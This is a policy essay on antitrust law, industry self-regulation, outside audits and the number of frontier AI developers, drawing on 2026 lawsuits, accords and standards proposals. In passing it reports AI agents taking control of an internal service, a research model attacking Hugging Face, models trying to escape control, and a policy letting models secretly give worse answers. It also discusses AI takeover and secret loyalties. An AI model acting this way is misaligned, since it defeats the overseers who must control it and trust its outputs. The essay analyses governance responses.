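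The treaty permits a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. An agreement that covered every leading developer would be hard to square with the last condition. The other three agreements are more likely to be allowed. Sharing threat information should raise few problems if the companies leave out commercial plans, and a 2023 regulation exempts many joint research projects, which could include common tests. A release threshold is again easier to defend if it is voluntary and open to all.

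### A lawsuit over public statements

A US court may soon have to decide how much coordination between AI developers competition law allows. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relies on Amodei's September essay, the other company heads' same-day public support for it, and the employees' July statement. The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually.

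The plaintiffs face at least two difficulties. Publicly supporting a proposal does not necessarily mean agreeing to carry it out, and the one commitment that OpenAI matched in September concerned evaluators, not speed. The plaintiffs may also have to show that they would otherwise have had better models. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available.

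Private exchanges would be riskier. Legal 500 also reports that a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that allegedly fed confidential room prices and occupancy figures into the same pricing software. An outside evaluator that monitored several developers would hold confidential information about rivals. It could tell each developer whether the others were following a rule, but passing on their release dates would risk a similar claim.

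The lawsuit also shows that competition law can conflict with what makes pacing last. A company's unconditional pledge to slow down is not an agreement, but Gan expects such pledges to fail. Conditional promises, like those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, are more likely to hold. But if one company promised to slow down only while another did, and the other accepted, a court could well treat this as an agreement.

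### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies sought a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Part of the dispute arises because some people responded to the narrow request and others to the broad one.

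Several officials and executives replied that existing law is enough. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern, though Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that nobody had asked for one by 17 September. Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he cited airlines as a precedent and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been in contact for several weeks.

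This is convincing for warnings and tests, but it does not show that an agreement on pace would be legal. Kanter sees no need for such an agreement, saying that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". People who think the race itself is the danger would reject that, so they disagree with Kanter more about how AI risk arises than about what the Sherman Act permits.

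Felstead accepts that most safety cooperation would probably survive a lawsuit, but argues that uncertainty still deters companies from trying it. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, gave them some reason for caution when he said that his team monitored collaboration among AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Felstead proposes new guidelines with a safe harbour, under which the agencies would promise not to challenge cooperation on safety research. He also supports an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law, and a narrow change to the 1993 Act that would allow temporary pauses under outside review.

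A developer can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a planned agreement. The department may decline to answer, which Felstead suspects discourages developers from asking. His evidence that competition law deters cooperation consists largely of companies' own requests for clarity. The contacts Lehane described suggest that the law does not deter all cooperation, but they do not show what the companies avoided discussing.

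FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects the developers of seeking protection from competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reports similar worries among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

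A safety standard could protect large companies from smaller competitors. If it costs $20 million to meet, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 20 percent for one with $100 million. The large companies would have a reason to write an expensive standard even if a cheaper one worked as well. This concern is weaker for sharing warnings, which costs little and can include small companies, and for a slowdown by the leaders alone, which would give their followers time to catch up. A limit on pace would protect the leaders mainly if it also applied to their followers.

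In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat the hardest case, an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the published answers, all anonymous, opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One expert said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another admitted that fear of lawsuits could deter useful cooperation, but thought that a standards organisation could work within existing law. A third preferred to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent the risks themselves. At least one would consider an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

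In the most searching answer, an expert argued that the Professional Engineers decision may rule out weighing safety against lost competition under existing law, and that accepting safety as a justification would invite similar arguments for many other social goals. The expert therefore wanted guidance, which is easier than a statute to amend or withdraw. But if the decision does rule out such weighing, the agencies can only promise not to sue. They cannot make a slowdown legal, and subscribers could still bring a case. Guidance that is easy to withdraw would also be an unreliable basis for an agreement meant to last for years.

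### Guidance and the defence bill in December 2026

The agencies do not seem to have issued new guidance on cooperation between rivals as of early December 2026. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that they opened a joint inquiry into replacement guidelines in February and stopped taking comments in May. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said the revision was still in progress. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to address AI. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but it covers how prosecutors judge companies' internal compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

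Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Claims Journal, citing an unnamed source, reported on 15 September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Neither report establishes that the exemption would be in the final text.

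By late November, the House had passed its version of the bill, and lawmakers hoped to finish the final one by the end of the year (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export limits to the bill. The bill had still not passed at the start of December, so the carve-out was not law, and it was unclear whether negotiators had kept it. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to start again.

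As described in September, the carve-out would protect only information sharing, which is already the safest of the four agreements. Two developers could warn each other that a model had tried to escape their control, but the carve-out would not protect an agreement to stop training such models.

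## Joint standards bodies, outside evaluators and voluntary accords

Developers can share warnings and run common tests with little antitrust risk, and they have founded or promised several joint arrangements to do one or both. Five questions help compare these arrangements.

- Who must join? If membership is optional, the least careful developer can stay out, and the containment of dangerous models depends mostly on that developer.
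- What may outsiders inspect? A finished model, a training run and a company's internal incident records reveal different problems.
- What can the body compel? A finding changes little if the developer can ignore it.
- Who pays? An inspector who earns a living from the inspected company has a reason to be lenient.
- What does the body publish? Rivals, customers and victims can act only on findings that reach them.

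| | Who must join | What outsiders may inspect | What it can compel | Who pays | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | Only what members choose to share | Nothing | Members | Research and advice, but not members' confidential warnings |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Nobody at first | Models before release | Not yet clear | Probably developers | Not yet clear |
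| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Work inside the company, on terms it accepts | Nothing | Left to each company | Left to each company |
| White House Accord | Nobody; six companies signed | Whether a company's safety controls work | Nothing | Each company hires its own auditor | No duty to publish audit results |
| Paris call | Nobody; six countries and ten companies signed | Some independent testing of models | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Companies disclose their models' capabilities, limits and risks |

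None of these arrangements gives anyone outside a company a clear power to stop a training run or a release.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to attack or misuse the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

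TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the forum, which is true only if Chinese companies are excluded. This gap is tolerable for sharing warnings, because five alert companies may be enough to spot an attack. It would matter much more if the forum tried to set a minimum standard of containment.

The agreement also depends on each member recognising when it has something to report, because the forum can only pass on warnings that members write. In early July 2026, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, but they saw this as a problem they had already fixed. Since the exchanges are confidential, outsiders also cannot tell whether members send many warnings or almost none.

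### A standards authority modelled on a brokers' regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test models itself. Under the plan, as TechCentral summarises it, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. Most of its board members would be independent technical experts. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model, whether American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

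The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with its direction but had argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

A 30-day review would give testers ten to fifteen times as long as the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular says it usually gets. It would also take up more than half of the seven weeks that a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. A developer could avoid most of the delay if the review ran alongside its own final tests. If it had to wait for the result while its rivals released freely, volunteering would put it at a serious disadvantage.

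Even a mandatory review at that stage would have come too late for the worst incidents of 2026. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was still a research model with no release date. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the general point that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute offers to help the industry write technical standards but does not seek to impose any.

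By mid-September, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working on Hassabis's idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The September reports describe a plan, and the authority does not seem to have opened by early December, though some accounts treat it as if it already existed.

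Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but dropped the idea after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

That change removes much of what makes the model work. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation funded by the US brokerage firms it regulates. But firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI authority that companies could leave at will would be funded by its industry, as FINRA is, but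 would lack FINRA's power over its members.

An oversight body with few members is less able to discipline them. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one and lose little of its fee income. If three developers each paid a third of the AI authority's budget, expelling one would cost the authority a third of its income and leave it with two companies to oversee. Each developer could therefore resist a harsh ruling by threatening to leave. More members would weaken that threat, and so would a law that made membership compulsory.

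Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that the founders will use the authority against everyone else. Aiden Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He asked who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect, though he did not object to guardrails themselves. A board with a majority of independent members would partly address this concern, provided that the founders could not choose and dismiss those members.

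Chinese developers are a harder problem. TechCentral notes that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make them submit their models. The US government can restrict access to its market, which gives it some leverage over companies that sell there but little over a company that publishes a model's weights abroad, since Americans can still download them.

### The White House Accord and the Paris call

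On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding.

The accord has four layers. A company first sets up controls to monitor its models during training and deployment for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and for unintended hacking. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that any faults are fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump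 and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, including the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Monitoring during training improves on a review just before release because it would also cover research models, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. The board committee could also help with a failure seen in that case, where warnings stayed with the staff who first noticed them. But the accord barely specifies how good the controls must be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Six companies could therefore all pass audits by six different auditors, each applying a different standard.

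The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, though doing so may attract antitrust scrutiny. For now, each company is setting its own standards. At the meeting on 3 December, they agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would implement their internal controls. CNA reports that each company would also aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The companies promised to have minimum internal standards by the same date, so a committee that met earlier might have nothing to measure compliance against.

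It is unclear who in government would respond if a company missed these dates. The administration created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate AI policy, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026) found its powers unclear.

BetaKit reports that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which was announced in November. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and the French developer Mistral. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of danger, shut down their systems when things go wrong, and develop and follow common technical standards.

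The promise to shut systems down goes further than anything in the accord. It is weakest for open-weight models, which Mistral is known for publishing. It is also unclear who would decide that things had gone wrong, or how anyone would enforce the commitments.

The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Six governments can still do something useful without them, such as giving each other's investigators a contact at each company. Their absence matters more for a standard of care, because companies have promised different practices. Google and Meta have promised one set in Washington, Cohere and Mistral have promised another in Paris, and only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have promised both. Cohere's signature suggests that its dispute with the larger companies is over who controls the rules, since it accepted common standards alongside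 two of them.

On 4 December, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles to executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes the principle that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Few other joint texts mention deployers. The principle does not define what share is proportionate, which leaves that question to courts and contracts. The principles are not meant as a basis for regulation.

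### Evaluators' income, access and freedom to speak

The accord's third layer and the planned authority both rely on outside evaluators. Few organisations have the skill to test a frontier model, and six companies have promised to hire auditors before the end of December. Most of these evaluators also need something from the developers they examine.

An industry with few developers gives evaluators fewer companies to watch, but it also makes it harder for them to be independent, because each customer provides a larger share of their income. Suppose an evaluator has four customers that each provide a quarter of its income, and a harsh report drives a customer away half the time. Each harsh report then costs the evaluator an average of 12.5 percent of its income. With 40 equal customers, the cost would be 1.25 percent.

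A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

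Developers could copy the central fund by paying a fee to a joint body that assigned the evaluators. Random assignment would be harder with only a few qualified evaluators, and repeating a test of a model's hacking skill costs far more than repeating a smoke measurement. The experiment also had the backing of a regulator that could punish polluters. Under the accord, each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, as the factories did before the experiment.

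A state can also decide which auditors to recognise. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits. A state could then withdraw recognition from a lenient certifier. Developers might, however, apply to several certifiers until one passes them. If each of five certifiers independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe developer, a developer that can apply to all five in turn has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, chance of being certified. Requiring every application and refusal to be public would remove most of that advantage.

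Outside evaluators often have more trouble getting access than money. METR and Redwood Research wrote a long independent analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only one week of it. An embedded evaluator, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit, would already be inside the company before anything went wrong. That evaluator might have asked why tests were continuing after OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking the rules in May. But the heads of OpenAI's own incident response had not heard about the agents' messages by early July, so working inside the company would not be enough. The evaluator would also need access to internal incident records and the staff who write them.

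Evaluators who spend a year inside one company may come to share their colleagues' assumptions or hesitate to embarrass them. Rotating evaluators between developers would reduce this risk and let them recognise faults they had seen at other companies. But they would also have to keep several rivals' secrets, and one evaluator's blind spots could spread through the industry.

Confidentiality limits what evaluators can do with what they learn. In August, Irregular would not say whether its fault had affected clients beyond those that had come forward. If evaluators had to report serious findings to a public authority, they could protect other companies without publishing a client's secrets. The public would still have to trust that authority, so evaluators should at least be free to publish their conclusions and state what they were not allowed to see. METR and Redwood Research published their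 findings, so outsiders could compare them with OpenAI's own report.

### Audits that leave speed free

Gan argues that even with independent auditors and good controls, the White House Accord would not slow the race, because each developer could still choose how much computing power to use for capability research. A developer that finished a month early would gain as much as it would without the accord.

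The accord could also lower risk by making developers put more effort into safety. Gan's model gives a rough limit on how much this could help. In its main case, three racing developers each spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety. The table shows the probability of catastrophe if an outside rule raised that share to 25 percent.

| | 5 percent on safety | 25 percent on safety |
|---|---|---|
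| Developers race | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Developers choose their own speed, but the prize ignores who is first | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| A common rule sets everyone's speed | 5.8% | 4.1% |

The reduction in the first row would be larger if developers did not speed up. At the original research share of 50 percent, Gan's formulas give a probability of about 46 percent. But the developers do speed up, as they do when the safety share only doubles. They raise their research share to 75 percent, which cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. The effect is similar if audits make safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount.

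A research share of 75 percent and a safety share of 25 percent leave no computing power to serve customers. The model allows this because revenue during the race does not count towards a developer's payoff. A real company needs income from customers to pay for its chips, so it probably could not speed up as much, and the safety gain might be larger than Gan calculates. But the accord does not commit a company to spend five times as much on safety.

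The table also gives a reason to value audits more than Gan's conclusion might suggest. Extra safety effort lowers the risk by 21 percentage points when developers race, but by less than 2 when a common rule sets their speed. Audits are therefore most valuable if no limit on speed is coming soon. Making the accord's four layers law would bind every developer but still let each choose its own speed.

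A common reply to Gan's argument is that audits can build the trust needed for a later limit. Gan's model cannot test this because it does not measure how well monitoring works, but the stag-hunt example from the discussion of pacing agreements allows a rough check. In that example, a developer with two rivals did better by holding off only if it was at least 77 percent sure that each rival would too. With four rivals, it had to be at least 87 percent sure.

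Suppose a developer is 70 percent sure of each rival. An auditor then examines every company, catches 60 percent of those that are secretly speeding up, and never accuses an honest one. If the auditor finds nothing at a rival, the developer's confidence in that rival rises to

0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 85 percent.

That is enough with two rivals but not quite enough with four, where the auditor would have to catch about two-thirds of cheats. Audits could therefore make a failed agreement workable, though larger groups need better auditors.

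The accord would build trust between rivals only if the companies widened its audits to cover development speed and agreed to share at least a yes or no answer with each other. Its auditors will check safety controls and report to the audited company's own board, so a clean report won't show how fast that company is training its next model. The auditors could still gain experience that would be useful later, such as how to read a developer's computing records without revealing its methods.

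Audits might also make a limit less likely. Mark Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as a reason for people to have more confidence in the technology. If voters and lawmakers conclude that the companies have the danger under control, they may see less need for a law limiting the pace of development. Both effects could occur at once, and it is hard to predict which would be stronger.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

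Other industries have tried to police themselves after a disaster, with very different results. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes engineers on loan from other companies, watches the plant's staff at work and then grades the plant. For years INPO announced the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so each could see whose plants were the worst. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when it set premiums. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but federal regulators can read them.

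Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply during the 1980s. The decline cannot all be credited to INPO, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. Their effects are also hard to separate because the two worked together. In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO's assessment had influence partly because the company needed the commission's permission to reopen the plant.

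The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had weaker support. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. For most of the 1990s no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

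*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members of the Responsible Care programme with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members improved no faster than the rest, with some signs that they improved more slowly. The programme also covered other areas, such as emergency planning, where it may have done more. Still, members had promised to cut pollution, and outsiders could measure whether they did.

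An industry body that doesn't inspect its members can attract companies that ignore its codes. Suppose the reputation a company gains from membership is worth $10 million a year, and following the codes costs $6 million. If a member that ignores the codes risks losing only its membership, it will follow them only if its chance of losing it is above 60 percent. Without inspections, that chance is close to zero. If an insurer would also charge a member caught ignoring the codes another $20 million, the member has $30 million at stake and will follow them if its chance of getting caught is above 20 percent.

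| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at risk belongs | Yes | No, only association members | No |
| Outsiders inspect the work | Yes, on site | No | Partly, with auditors still to come |
| A bad result costs money | Yes, through insurance | Hardly | Not under the accord |
| A regulator can shut a member down | Yes | Only in some cases | Untested as a routine power |
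| Members compete for the same customers | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

AI developers now resemble the chemical companies more than the nuclear operators, but some of their differences from the nuclear operators would be easy to reduce. The accord promises outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in its first decade. Insurers could ask to see the auditors' reports before covering a developer or a large deployer. TechCentral describes the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, about a month before Hassabis published his plan, as proof that the US government can switch off the most powerful models overnight. A developer would take a standards body more seriously if a bad report from it could lead to a shutdown order.

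The small number of leading developers should also help. Meetings of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) embarrassed executives because the industry was small enough to gather in one room, and the heads of the leading AI companies would be an even smaller group.

Competition is much harder to change. American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so one could lend its best engineers to another without losing customers. They also had reason to fear that another meltdown anywhere would turn the public against every nuclear plant. An AI developer may expect a rival's accident to bring new rules for everyone, but it may also expect to win the rival's customers. Sharing the lessons of a break-in does a developer little harm, and several did so in the summer of 2026. Letting a competitor's engineers watch it train its next model would do it far more harm,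 so the inspectors would have to come from somewhere other than rival developers.

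## The case for fewer developers and the case for several

Nuclear operators could police one another partly because they hardly competed. One way to reduce competition in AI would be to have fewer developers, or only one. People often confuse this with giving every developer the same rules, or with putting one body in charge of checking them.

| | One | Several |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | A single project trains all the frontier models | Competing companies train them, as now |
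| **Sets of rules** | Every developer must meet the same standard | Each developer follows its own policy |
| **Overseers** | One agency inspects everyone | Agencies and outside evaluators divide the work |

A country can choose between one and several separately for each row. The United States has thousands of banks that follow much the same rules under several federal and state supervisors, and dozens of nuclear reactors under a single safety regulator. The AI executives who asked for restraint in September 2026 wanted common rules. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that they were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, which would not change the number of developers.

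A thought experiment separates the effect of the number of developers from the effect of rules. In one country, ten developers obey an enforced rule that sets their pace and their safety tests. In another, a single developer obeys no rule. Neither country has a race, because the ten cannot gain by hurrying and the single developer has no competitors. In Gan's model, the single developer would move at the same pace as the ten if their rule maximised their joint earnings. But a government can write a stricter rule to protect the public, while the single developer considers the public's interests only as far as they affect its profits.

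*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when developers release a product that may be unsafe, and shows that their caution depends on liability. In an invented example, a safe product earns its developer $1 billion and is worth another $3 billion to customers, while an unsafe one does $40 billion of harm. If the developer must release the product now or never, society gains on average from its release when the chance that it is unsafe is below 4/(4 + 40), or 9 percent. A developer that would have to pay for only $4 billion of the harm releases the product whenever that chance is below 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. The two limits match only if the developer would have to pay $10 billion. Removing a developer's competitors therefore does not make it as cautious as the public would want.

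Even with their rule, the ten developers are at a disadvantage because any of them could have a serious accident. If the single developer has a 5 percent chance of one each year, the rule must hold each of the ten to about 0.5 percent for their country to be equally safe. A rule that only halved each developer's risk, from 5 to 2.5 percent, would leave the country with a 22 percent chance of at least one serious accident each year.

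### What fewer developers would make easier

In most models of AI races, fewer rivals put less pressure on one another to hurry. A common rule could remove the same pressure without closing any company, so this argument for fewer developers depends on doubting that governments will enforce one. That doubt is reasonable, since no such rule bound the leading developers in December 2026. But merging American developers would not end a race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the two countries would leave less time for safety work and make cooperation on it harder.

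With fewer developers, it is also less likely that one of them is reckless, and the same paper suggests that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. But a merged company would inherit the chips, staff and customers of the companies it replaced. If three developers merge and the new company runs as many dangerous experiments as the three did, the chance of an accident may hardly change.

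Inspection would also be easier with fewer developers. An agency with sixty inspectors could send twenty to each of three developers, but only six to each of ten. However, inspectors with only one developer to examine have nothing to compare it with. If that developer claims that a safeguard would take three years to build, they can't point to a rival that built one sooner.

Finally, with fewer developers, an agreement would need fewer signatures. If three American and three Chinese developers had to agree on a pace, merging the American ones would reduce the parties from six to four, and merging both groups would leave two. Two parties can detect and answer cheating more easily than six. But the two would probably be national projects, and their governments may trust each other less than companies do.

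### What several developers protect against

When there are several developers, one can fail without stopping everything that depends on AI. Choi and colleagues point out that banks, hospitals and other critical services increasingly rely on a few models, so a flaw in one could disrupt many services at once. A second supplier helps only if customers can switch quickly and the suppliers do not share the fault. Developers depend on the same chip makers and often on the same cloud companies, so there are fewer independent suppliers than developers.

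Rivals can also expose one another's faults, as the disclosures of summer 2026 showed. They have a commercial reason to look for faults that customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead developers to spend considerable sums on preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from quality. But it argues that frontier developers neglect research into rare catastrophes. A developer gains little from pointing out a danger that its own models share and that has not yet hurt anyone.

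Several developers may try different safety methods, which raises the chance that one of them works. That benefit is small if they all build their systems in much the same way, and similarity can also lead them to compete more recklessly. In the model by Choi and colleagues, releasing first gives a developer a larger share of the market only if both products turn out to be safe, because if only one is safe, its developer gets the whole market anyway. If each of two products has a 40 percent chance of being safe, both are safe 16 percent of the time when their risks are independent, and 40 percent of the time when they are always safe or unsafe together. Developers with similar products therefore have more reason to release early.

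Under other conditions, similarity makes developers release too late, because each waits to learn from the other's experience. The analysis also assumes that a developer can stop the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it, which would not be true of an open-weight model or one that had escaped control.

Regulators have more bargaining power when they can do without any one company. If five equal developers serve the market and a regulator suspends one, a fifth of customers have to find another supplier. If there is only one developer, suspending it cuts off everyone, so the regulator may hesitate. The best objection is that several companies can lobby together, or threaten to move to a country with weaker rules.

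The remaining argument is that nobody should have so much power, however careful they are. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, cites an Anthropic policy under which its models could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to a private company assuming the decision was its own to make. A lone developer could more easily have ignored the complaints, because its users would have had no other developer to switch to. Yet spreading the technology widely also gives power to people who would misuse it, and Konwinski accepts that cyberattacks and biological weapons are real dangers.

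### One Western project

The research organisation Forethought examined the extreme case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it calls a rough research note. Forethought compares a single project with several and expects the following effects.

| | Expected effect of a single project | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | Less, but perhaps not much less | Regulation could also reduce it, and rivals sometimes compete on safety |
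| Racing between the US and China | Unclear | China might merge its own projects and speed up |
| Security against theft | Unclear | A single project would be harder to rob but more tempting |
| Concentration of power | Greater | Good design might limit it |

The second row is paradoxical because, if pooling Western computing power made the American project faster, the United States could build a larger lead and then slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing it. But bureaucracy might slow the pooled project, or the project might provoke China into blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to order a pause even with a comfortable lead.

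Forethought gives three reasons why a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies could. Together, these conditions would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control, for example by training AI systems with secret loyalties. Rules could require the project to sell access and submit to checks, but a government could repeal those rules more easily than a company could escape competition.

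That worry about rules has a precedent. The US Atomic Energy Commission ran the country's nuclear weapons programme from 1947, and later both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it was putting promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress gave the safety work to a separate commission. A national AI project would need a separate overseer from the start.

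Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. It stresses that this is a best guess and that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. The conclusion could be wrong if, for example, governments cannot secure several projects or regulate the race between them. Forethought also puts the risk of AI takeover from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many others give.

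The choice between one project and several can depend on that last estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that merging the projects into one would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 10 percent, merging removes 2 points of takeover risk and adds 3 points of dictatorship risk, so it increases the total. If the takeover risk is 40 percent, merging removes 8 points and adds 3, so it reduces the total. The two effects are equal when the takeover risk is 15 percent.

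A reader replied that the essay had left out the main argument for fewer projects. The reader compared each attempt to build AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous systems, so more projects mean more draws, even if nobody races. In the reader's view, attack is easier than defence, and a safe system built three months earlier would give little protection against a dangerous one. The reader made a similar point about theft. If spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single project and a 33 percent chance at each of three, they have a 70 percent chance of stealing from at least one of the three. By the same calculation, three projects would be as secure as one only if the chance at each were about 21 percent.

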